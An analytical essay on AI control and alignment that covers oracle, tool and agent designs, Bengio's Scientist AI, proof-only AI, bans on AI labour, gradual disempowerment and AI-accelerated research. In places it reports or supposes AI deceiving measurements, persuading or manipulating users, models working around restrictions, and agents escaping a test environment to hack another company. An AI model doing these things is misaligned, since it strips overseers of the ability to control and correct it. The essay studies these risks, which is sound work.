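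On the same day, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He is talking about control of the systems themselves, but he includes alignment in control. The first of his four proposed international guardrails is that AI does what we want, and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Doing what we want is alignment in the sense that requires an AI to succeed as well as try. The ability to step in is close to what Li and colleagues call controllability.

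Burnham also warned about AI systems that could "build themselves without human control". Here he meant that people would no longer direct the development of new AI, which could happen even if every existing system obeyed its instructions. His principle seems to allow a government to delegate decisions to AI only as long as ministers can notice mistakes and intervene.

The warning from Burnham's advisers was partly about alignment. In a letter dated 29 November, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute told him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety and security techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

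AI companies' safety policies mix the two subjects in a similar way. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's policy on loss of control focuses on whether the company can understand and oversee its systems. The policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treats malicious use and loss of control as the two main categories of risk. xAI assesses the risk of loss of control by measuring tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which many researchers would discuss under "alignment".

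### A definition from engineering

Engineers use "control" in a precise sense, to mean adjusting an input so that an output behaves as desired, as a thermostat adjusts a heater to keep a room at 20 degrees. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes putting control theory at the centre of alignment research. Perrier thinks much existing work consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and that researchers lack a common way to describe how different safety measures affect one another.

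The proposal divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from physical circuits up through training and behaviour to government policy. A simple example connects training with behaviour. Let *w* stand for the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, *u* for the adjustment at each step, and *y* for a measured score, such as how toxic the model's answers are. Then

*w*(next) = *w* − *u* + noise, and *y* = *c* · *w* + noise,

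where *c* describes how the model's internal numbers affect the score. If developers know *c*, they can calculate adjustments that keep *y* close to a target despite the noise. In this sense, training a model to behave well is a way of controlling it, so alignment becomes a kind of control.

Nobody knows of a *c* that describes a large language model's behaviour this simply. Perrier acknowledges that critics consider formal methods infeasible for such systems, but replies that some branches of control theory handle uncertainty and can give probabilities where guarantees are impossible.

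The example is harder to adapt to an AI that is hiding its goals. The noise in these equations is random, but a deceptive AI could deliberately produce good scores whenever it thought it was being measured. Perrier suggests using game theory for such cases. Developers would still have to choose the target for *y*, which is harder than setting a thermostat to 20 degrees because there is no agreed number for "what people want".

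## Is a superintelligence safer if it only answers questions or gives advice?

Researchers seldom ask whether a superintelligence would be safer in "non-labour roles", meaning uses that replace no paid human work, such as companionship or private advice. They instead debate two related kinds of limit. One restricts how an AI may act, for example by letting it answer questions but not send emails or run machines. The other restricts which human work AI takes over. An AI can meet one limit without meeting the other. An AI that only answers questions could replace most tax advisers, while a robot companion could move freely around a house without replacing any paid worker.

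Limiting what a superintelligence can do is attractive because it seems to avoid both the control problem and the alignment problem. If it can only give advice, people still decide what happens, so its goals may not have to be exactly right.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes four types of AI that differ in how much they do without people. *Superintelligence 15*, from the reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

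- An oracle does nothing but answer questions. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-term objectives.
- A tool shows its user results or plans and does not act on them.

Suppose a city wants less traffic. An oracle could say which junctions cause the most delay. A genie would retime the traffic lights when told to, and a sovereign would manage the city's traffic for years as it saw fit. A tool would show engineers several timetables for the lights, with their predicted effects, and let them choose.

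The types overlap. An oracle might be a tool with no goals of its own, or an agent that people allow to act only by answering. Such an agent could have goals for what people do with its answers. A genie can also be hard to distinguish from a sovereign, since a command such as "keep the traffic moving" has no end point and would keep the genie acting indefinitely, as a sovereign does.

Bostrom thinks that each type could more or less do the work of the others. People could ask an oracle for blueprints for a sovereign and build it, or tell a sovereign to behave like an oracle. He therefore treats the types as having the same ultimate capabilities but taking different approaches to the control problem.

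He also doubts that anyone can simply rank them by safety. A genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, and people who plan to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. But an oracle that works perfectly will also help its owner carry out terrible plans. With a sovereign that has good goals, the outcome would not depend on one person's character, though people might be unable to correct the sovereign if its goals turned out to be bad.

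### Karnofsky's route planner

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting AI that works as a tool. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and see another. The program plans routes much better than Karnofsky can, but it has no reason to trick him into taking one.

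In Karnofsky's comparison, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its probable results and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, as they already did in most software, and have the program explain the action instead of carrying it out.

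Such a tool would have no goals, so nobody would have to confine it as they would a hostile oracle. It could also be intelligent enough to help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make MIRI's existing theories unnecessary. If it needed more data, it could recommend how to collect them and let its users decide whether to do so.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* points out that Google Maps has a goal in a loose sense: to make the pixels on a screen show the shortest route. That goal leaves out almost everything else, including whether anyone drives the route. So safety depends less on whether a system has a goal than on whether its goal extends to what people do after reading the screen.

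Before Karnofsky's critique, Yudkowsky had argued that an oracle needs goals even to think. It has to choose what to learn and which lines of reasoning to follow, and very few choices lead to a superintelligent answer. He thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone telling the time doesn't notice the work their brain does, or that they had to look at a watch. Karnofsky found this argument vague, and replied that existing software performs powerful searches without acting on the results.

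Karnofsky is right about existing route planners, but they search only among the roads on a map that people made. A tool asked to cure a disease would have to decide what to investigate, so it would reach its plan through many steps that no programmer had foreseen.

According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Yudkowsky also replied that tools raise design and safety problems similar to those of agents. One problem is how to score the tool's explanations. If developers score an explanation by the result it leads to, a false explanation may score best because it gets the user to follow a good plan. If they score it by how well the user understands the plan, plans that are easy to understand may score higher than plans that work. Developers would have to specify what a good explanation is, which is itself a small alignment problem.

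### How a tool can become an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes how a tool AI, given almost any goal, could recommend that its owner turn it into an agent with that goal. The tool looks for the most effective way to use its owner's resources, and the most effective resource may be the tool itself, so this may be the best plan. The plan becomes better as the tool gets smarter.

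For example, a hospital might ask a tool how to shorten its waiting times. Staff take hours to act on the tool's advice, so the highest-scoring plan might be to let the tool make the bookings itself. The hospital could see what this plan involves and refuse. But Armstrong worries about less obvious plans, such as a complicated project that creates an agent as a side effect, or a plan that leads people to consult the tool so often that they end up following its advice automatically.

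One commenter objected that a tool would stop after finishing its task, since it is passive by default. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't rule out a plan that creates an agent. This seems right, but Armstrong goes too far in saying that the tool would be "motivated" to make people carry out the plan. A tool can rank a plan first without caring whether anyone follows it. People could also tell it to leave out plans that create agents, if they could define and recognise such plans.

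People may turn tools into agents without any such advice, because agents are more useful. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that anyone who keeps a person in charge of each decision will lose to competitors who don't. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, a faster AI can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. For example, if an AI takes one second to reach a decision and a person takes nine seconds to approve it, making the AI a thousand times faster reduces the total from ten seconds to just over nine. Removing the person reduces it to one second.

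Gwern's other example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, people mainly chose between moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing opening moves.

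The case for removing people from decisions is unusually strong in chess, because everyone agrees what counts as winning. A person who approves a hospital's budget also decides what the hospital should try to achieve, and someone still has to decide that even if an AI plans better than people do. But managers competing with faster hospitals may be tempted to make that decision less often.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. In a medical trial, for instance, researchers can learn more from the same number of patients if they adjust the trial as results come in. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when to act should never do worse than a tool. The agent can always choose to only communicate, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can act when acting would do better.

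This proof is about performance, not safety, and the agent's extra options include harmful ones. Gwern also counts as actions many things that happen entirely inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine closely. Developers could let a tool do these things without giving it any way to act on the world. The advantage tools would lose is the ability to run their own experiments, though people could run some of those for them.

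Karnofsky had anticipated the argument that competition would push people to build agents. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent to win a race would also ignore whatever MIRI discovered about making agents safe. He saw this as a reason for security measures to stop such people. That is a fair reply to MIRI, but it means that restricting AI to tools protects us only if somebody enforces the restriction.

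### Advice that nobody can check

The more a superintelligence's advice goes beyond what people already know, the more useful it can be, but the less they can judge it for themselves. A driver can usually tell if a suggested route is absurd, but it is much harder to tell whether a new molecule is safe.

A summary doesn't solve this problem. Gwern cites Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or describe the plan as attractively as possible. *Superintelligence 15* raises a similar doubt about a genie that describes what it will do before doing it. Any description of a complicated future must leave out nearly everything. If the genie has misunderstood what people value and doesn't know where, it won't know which details to mention. People also tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a system, so they can end up approving its plans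 with little thought.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, even if finding them took a supercomputer. Bostrom thinks an oracle could be useful for questions like this even if its goals differed from ours. But the answer to "Should we carry out this plan?" is seldom so easy to check.

Even an AI that gave only harmless-sounding advice might need dangerous abilities. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall a proposal they heard from senior people in AI. The AI would only talk, but it would use superhuman rhetorical skill to persuade politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development.

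Yudkowsky and Soares object to the manipulation, but they also think the proposal underestimates how hard it would be to persuade people. Nobody would want to meet a machine known for persuading anyone of anything. To succeed anyway, it would have to predict the reactions of wary people to many possible remarks, then steer them towards an unlikely result. They think this would require very general reasoning skills, which the AI could also use to escape its operators' control, just as an AI trained to drive red cars would also be able to drive blue ones.

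They add that if good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can present those arguments now, and if only superhuman persuasion would work, the AI has a dangerous ability. This seems to refute the idea that an AI must be harmless because it only talks. The argument doesn't show that the AI would try to escape, which depends on its goals. The danger is also smaller with modest advice, such as help with a tax form, because an AI far short of superintelligence can give it.

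### Could everyone agree to build only oracles?

*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) responds to the argument that agents will outcompete oracles. Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that somebody could build a capable oracle that gave honest answers and didn't manipulate people. He offered the post with low confidence. In 2022 he added that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking, but its arguments don't depend on whether he still holds them.

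A weak oracle can help people build a stronger one. They could ask it for advice on its design and make the changes themselves, which Byrnes called bootstrapping. They could also ask it how to build a safe agent. So an oracle that is too limited at first might not stay that way.

Byrnes argued that competition is a problem for safe agents too. Even if researchers learned to build them, someone could always get more done with an agent that had fewer restrictions. Byrnes concluded that people would have to agree at some point not to build the most powerful system they could. He thought that oracles might be a good place to stop, since they could already speed up research and help people think more clearly.

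A limit on the AI's output might also be easier to enforce. Byrnes proposed a rule that general AI may do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". Inspectors could check this more easily than a rule that an agent's effects on the world must be small. He also thought a rogue employee could quite easily remove the restraints from a safe agent, but that turning an oracle into an agent might take more work.

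The rule's scope is unclear, because Byrnes wanted to exempt narrow systems such as robots but was unsure where to draw the line. A commenter expected companies to insist that their profitable systems were still narrow after each upgrade. Ordinary software can also read an oracle's answers and carry them out, so inspectors would have to examine both the oracle and whatever people connect to it. This software can be simple when the oracle is a language model, so the technical barrier that Byrnes hoped for may be low.

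His argument is still a useful correction to Gwern's. Competition makes a rule against agents hard to keep, but the same would be true of most other safety rules. If people can't agree on any limit that requires a sacrifice, safe agents will face competition from unsafe ones too.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

AI companies have mostly moved toward building agents, as Gwern predicted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observed that by early 2025 the leading companies were increasingly trying to build agents that could do almost any task. The paper proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

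Scientist AI's designers claim that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, ways to act on the world ("affordances"), and a preference for some outcomes over others. They think removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no preferences about outcomes, and its only action would be to report probabilities. If asked whether a drug damages the liver, it would weigh the theories that fit the evidence and might answer "12 percent".

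Developers now train language models to continue human writing, and then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the writing, and that the rewards may train it to flatter or manipulate people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training they propose would avoid both problems.

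The training data would label most writing as something somebody said. If an engineer wrote that a bridge is safe, the data would record that the engineer wrote this, and the AI would treat the bridge's actual safety as an unknown to infer from all the evidence. Users could then ask whether the bridge is safe, instead of what an engineer would say about it.

The training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning developers never reward the AI for what happens after people use its predictions. If they rewarded an AI whenever its forecasts came true, it could score well by announcing that a bank was about to fail, because frightened customers would withdraw their money and make the bank fail. An AI trained only to explain a fixed set of past data gets no such reward. It could still predict that its announcement would cause a panic, but training would not have taught it to prefer that result.

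Separate software would handle any actions. Before an agent took a step, the AI would estimate how likely the step was to cause harm, and the software would block it if the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The same check could apply to the AI's own answers.

The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some over others, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

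chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to make a few enormous errors or to call many harmful actions safe in a coordinated way. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences.

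How reassuring the proof is depends on these two numbers, which the paper supports with argument but does not measure in a working system. The argument may be weaker if questions about catastrophes are rare in the training data. A predictor could then answer them badly with little effect on its overall score, so the argument would rest mainly on such predictors being rare to begin with. The guarantee also covers only harm that an ideal reasoner could foresee from the available evidence.

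It is also hard to tell whether an AI is reporting what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can reward true answers in training and still get an AI that is dishonest in unfamiliar situations. Scientist AI would have to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the probabilities of those reasons would influence its answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs the AI couldn't put into words might stay hidden.

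Even if the predictor worked perfectly, people could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. The 2025 paper suggests using another copy of the predictor to screen questions and answers for danger, and says that laws and treaties would also be necessary. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

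Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero. LawZero has not yet shown a finished system. The 2026 paper sets out what labelling training data must achieve but gives no complete method for doing it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* These products will first be used to monitor agents that other companies build.

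### An AI that outputs only proofs

Mathematical proofs avoid the problem of advice that nobody can check. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a simple program can check every step. If the checker works, it rejects any invalid proof, however clever or hostile the AI is. People wouldn't have to read the proof, so the AI would have little opportunity to manipulate them. Carlsmith gives a similar example of "handling" the alignment problem, in which people can trust a superintelligence only with mathematical research.

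Some risks would remain. The checker confirms the statement that people wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. A proof can also contain a method that someone could misuse, such as a faster way to break a code. But these risks are much smaller than those of following a superintelligence's advice on how to run a country.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object that if an AI were limited to writing proofs, its proofs wouldn't save anyone. They ask what it could prove that would stop the next AI from getting hold of a biological laboratory and ruining the future. "I am safe to use" is an English sentence and has no mathematical proof. If people could state precisely what it would mean for an AI's huge tangle of computations to be safe, they would already understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof. A worldwide ban on every AI except proof-writers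 might work, but the protection would come from the ban.

AI has since proved some very important statements. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about hard problems assume. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reported that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI.

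These results changed mathematics and computer science, but they did not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. That fits what Yudkowsky and Soares expected, but it is weak evidence for their claim because nobody chose these problems to make AI safer. Proofs might help in smaller ways, such as showing that the software around an AI lacks a particular kind of flaw, but nobody has yet named a theorem that would do much more.

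### Limits on use and limits on ability

A rule that an AI may only write proofs limits how people use it without removing its other abilities. A version of Claude found the central algorithm in Anthropic's published refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and people also use Claude models to write software and run long tasks. A pocket calculator is limited in a stronger sense, because no one could use it to persuade a politician.

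A limit on use works only while people keep to it and the AI doesn't get around it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use, mostly by working around restrictions instead of stopping. Those models were far from superintelligent. The limit can also end suddenly if a company changes its policy or someone steals the model.

Limiting the AI's ability would avoid both problems, but it would sacrifice more of the AI's usefulness. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue's victory at chess did little for the economy, while ChatGPT made people expect enormous changes, and they attribute the difference to ChatGPT's greater generality. As with Bostrom's stunting, an AI limited enough to be safe may not be worth building. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this trade-off by keeping the ability and removing the goals. In Bostrom's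 terms, that is largely motivation selection, so developers would still have to succeed at shaping the AI's goals, even if they intend it to have none.

A superintelligence that only answers questions is safer than the same system with direct control of factories and weapons, because someone has to act on its answers before they can do harm. How much safer depends on whether that person understands the advice and is free to reject it. A superintelligent companion or private adviser might replace no paid work, but it would know its users intimately and could advise hundreds of millions of them at once.

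## What would change if AI were kept out of paid work?

Suppose a law let people use AI for companionship, private advice and hobbies, but banned using it in place of a paid worker. The law would be hard to apply because people are paid to do nearly everything AI can do. Tax advisers sell advice, illustrators sell drawings, therapists charge to listen to people's problems, and AI companies pay researchers to improve AI.

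Lawmakers could ask whether a particular use takes work from anyone. But when someone asks an AI to check a lease, an inspector couldn't tell whether they would otherwise have hired a solicitor or just signed it. A ban on business use would be easier to apply, but solicitors would still lose work if millions of tenants asked an AI about their own leases. Banning AI from whole tasks, such as legal advice, would prevent that, but it would also rule out most of the private uses that lawmakers wanted to allow.

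If an AI lets one accountant do the work of ten, the firm can keep its accountant and say it has replaced nobody, even though it will never hire the other nine. A strict ban would therefore have to cover any work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, including work in government offices and armies. It would still allow AI companions and private advisers.

### How much power people give and how much AI takes

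Carlsmith's cases of rogue AI differ in how much power people gave the AIs and how much the AIs seized. They range from an AI that nobody is using and that escapes from a laboratory test to AIs that already run companies, courts and armies, perhaps with legal rights.

A ban on AI labour would mostly help where people would otherwise have given AIs a lot of power. For example, a rogue AI might be unstoppable once it controlled a country's electricity, banks and police. If people had already put it in charge of all three, it would only have to stop taking orders, rather than take each one from someone who might resist or raise the alarm. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory can sabotage computer security more easily if it does most of the security work.

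Banning AI from paid work would do little to prevent an AI from escaping during a test, because an AI being tested isn't doing paid work. Developers would still have to train and test AI companions, for example. The OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment in 2026 and hacked another company hadn't replaced any workers.

How much the ban would improve safety depends on how hard it is for an AI to seize power when it starts with none. If MIRI is right that a conflict with a superintelligence would be hopelessly one-sided, it hardly matters whether the AI had a job beforehand. But if seizing power is slow and difficult, people would have more time to notice and stop an AI that starts with no authority.

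### Why states and companies look after people

People could also lose power without any AI seizing it, even if every AI involved did what its user asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people may lose their influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it may matter even more that these systems can't run without people.

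In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Companies supply coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, a smaller share of GDP would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, suggest what happens when a government needs its people less. Their governments can give taxpayers less attention and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If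 it also used AI for policing, it would have less reason to worry about officers refusing orders.

A ban on AI labour looks more promising than a basic income for protecting people's leverage over the state, since it would preserve both their wages and the state's need for workers. A basic income could replace the wages but not the leverage, because citizens would rely for money on a state that no longer needed their work.

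Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than today, but they have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the more extreme one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" in an unusually wide sense. They call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Developers could thus align every AI with its user, and society could still be misaligned.

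### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, companies that replace workers get richer, use the money to influence politics, and then replace more workers. In real societies, workers also organise, voters turn against governments, and some countries reject what others adopt. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, so the biggest upheaval could come before AI can replace most of them.

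This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it is a weaker reason to relax, because the opposition might lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend some of their new wealth on shaping public opinion, and think governments may use AI to predict and prevent protests.

Slow change could also weaken the opposition. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that workers may unite if many lose their jobs quickly, but may blame themselves for not learning new skills if the losses are gradual. Wages could be a misleading warning sign as well. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

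States already look after many people whose work they don't need, which is another reason to doubt the thesis. Democratic governments spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its large oil revenue. Institutions can evidently outlast the conditions that produced them. But pensioners' votes count partly because officials, judges and police officers carry out the result, and AI might take those jobs. Nobody can test the thesis on a past case, because no state has ever been able to do without people entirely.

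Even owning the AIs might not let people keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an example from the researcher Beren Millidge: the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership would be even less help to people who start with no shares.

### Influence without a job

Even under a perfectly enforced ban, AI could still influence people through culture. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can supply unlimited affection, patience and understanding, which people often can't get enough of from each other. They imagine AI companions acting as friends, advisers, romantic partners and therapists. Therapists and some advisers are paid workers, but friends aren't, so a ban on paid work wouldn't stop AI from filling that role.

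Many young people already use AI in these ways. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports on Gallup's online surveys of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and 33 percent had used it as a companion.

About 93 percent of people who used AI as a friend also had at least one strong friendship in person. In most countries, they were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12 percent of those in Poland. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

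Gault's figures cover how people use AI but don't measure how often it changes anyone's mind. Still, twice as many young people had asked it for advice as had used it as a companion, and advice is a fairly direct way to affect what someone does. A superintelligence that advised a third of a country's voters might sway an election without holding any office. It could also advise a minister every evening on which bills to support, while the minister still held the paid job.

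### Four ways to lose power

A strict ban on AI labour would affect some ways of losing power to AI much more than others.

| Route | Effect of the ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes from a safety test | Leaves it open | Developers would still train and test AI for uses that replace nobody |
| AIs seize functions that people have already handed over | Narrows it | People would still run companies, courts and armies, but some might come to rely on an AI's private advice |
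| People gradually lose influence | Narrows it | States and companies would still need workers, but AI companions and advisers could still shape culture and politics |
| AI speeds up AI research | Closes it only if the ban covers AI research and companies obey it; otherwise leaves it open | Companies can use AI for their own research without selling its labour to anyone |

The last route could also make the others possible again. A model that speeds up research can help its developers build a more capable model, which may speed up research further. The developers could reach superintelligence this way even if AI did no paid work outside the companies that make it.

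### When AI works on AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on staff, computing power and the performance of the company's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI.) METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

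*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an estimate that varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

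The figure of 80 percent is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas and need computing power to test them:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If AI doubled research labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubled the computing power it used for experiments, progress would be twice as fast. A company with more ideas to test has a reason to buy more computing power, so Tadepalli thinks some of the acceleration attributed to AI comes from these purchases. Counting the purchases separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. However, some of that computing power may be worth buying only because AI supplies more ideas to test, so removing AI from the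 research could slow progress by more than this share suggests.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already met it.

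Faster research does not mean that existing models are catastrophically dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A ban on replacing workers might not apply to an AI that makes every researcher twice as productive, because the company need not lay anyone off and might even hire more. A ban on AI doing research at all would apply, but inspectors would have to find out whether a person or an AI had thought of each experiment. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but still couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Tadepalli's analysis supports limits on the computing power that companies use for research, which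 inspectors could probably measure more easily than the origin of an idea.

### Keeping the tools and barring the replacements

Even if everyone obeyed a ban on AI labour, workers whose jobs AI could do would have less leverage than they have today. If AI were ready to do nurses' jobs, for example, hospitals would need nurses only because of the law, and a nurses' strike would give the government a reason to repeal it. Nurses don't face that risk today because nobody can replace all of them with machines.

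In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by not building AI that can replace people wholesale. He identifies three properties that together make such replacement possible: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is very good at its task but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a general chatbot may need constant supervision. People combine all three. Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building AI that combines them at or above the highest human level, while allowing powerful tools that lack at least one.

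These tools need not be tools in Bostrom's sense, since a narrow system could act on its own. Aguirre's proposal limits which AI exists, while a labour ban limits what people use AI for. A translation program might therefore put translators out of work and still be legal under his proposal. A superintelligent companion that could act independently would be illegal even if it took nobody's job.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce such a limit through computing power. They would require companies to report how much they use, and set hard caps on how much can go into training a model and running it. Developers of AI with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from liability. The strictest safety rules would apply to the most capable systems. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so inspectors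 could concentrate on them and their customers, whereas a labour ban would require them to check almost every workplace.

He wants these limits even if researchers solve the alignment problem. AI that reliably did what its users wanted could still concentrate power in a few companies or replace most workers. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, explains why people may lose control even if they keep their jobs. A chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers will feel pressure to use one too. If the advice is consistently good, the executive may end up doing little more than clicking "yes, go ahead".

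Competition also makes these limits hard to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues note that the more money a restriction costs, the more companies gain by getting around it. A country that gave up AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't, and the strongest economies could be those where people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, though possibly important ones, and think success would depend on international cooperation.

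Sterri and Skjelbred make a more specific objection to restricting only the use of AI. Investors could keep paying for research while they lobbied against the ban, and the temptation to lift it would grow as the unused systems became more capable. When the ban ended, companies would release very powerful AI all at once, without the experience that gradual use would have given them. Unemployment would also rise much faster than if AI had spread slowly.

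A supporter of the labour ban could reply that investors wouldn't pay for all this research if they couldn't sell AI labour. Aguirre thinks much of the race to build such AI is about replacing workers and capturing part of the world's $100 trillion in annual output. Without that potential revenue, companies might build less capable AI, which would make both escapes from testing and runaway research less likely. But this argument holds only if investors expect the ban to last. If they think it will end in five years, they may keep spending to be ready when it does.

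Sterri and Skjelbred prefer a ban on advanced AI research, and suggest that people who want one could allow or even speed up automation so that angry workers demand a ban. They admit this is ethically dubious. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. AI could also become dangerous before it had replaced enough workers to cause a revolt.

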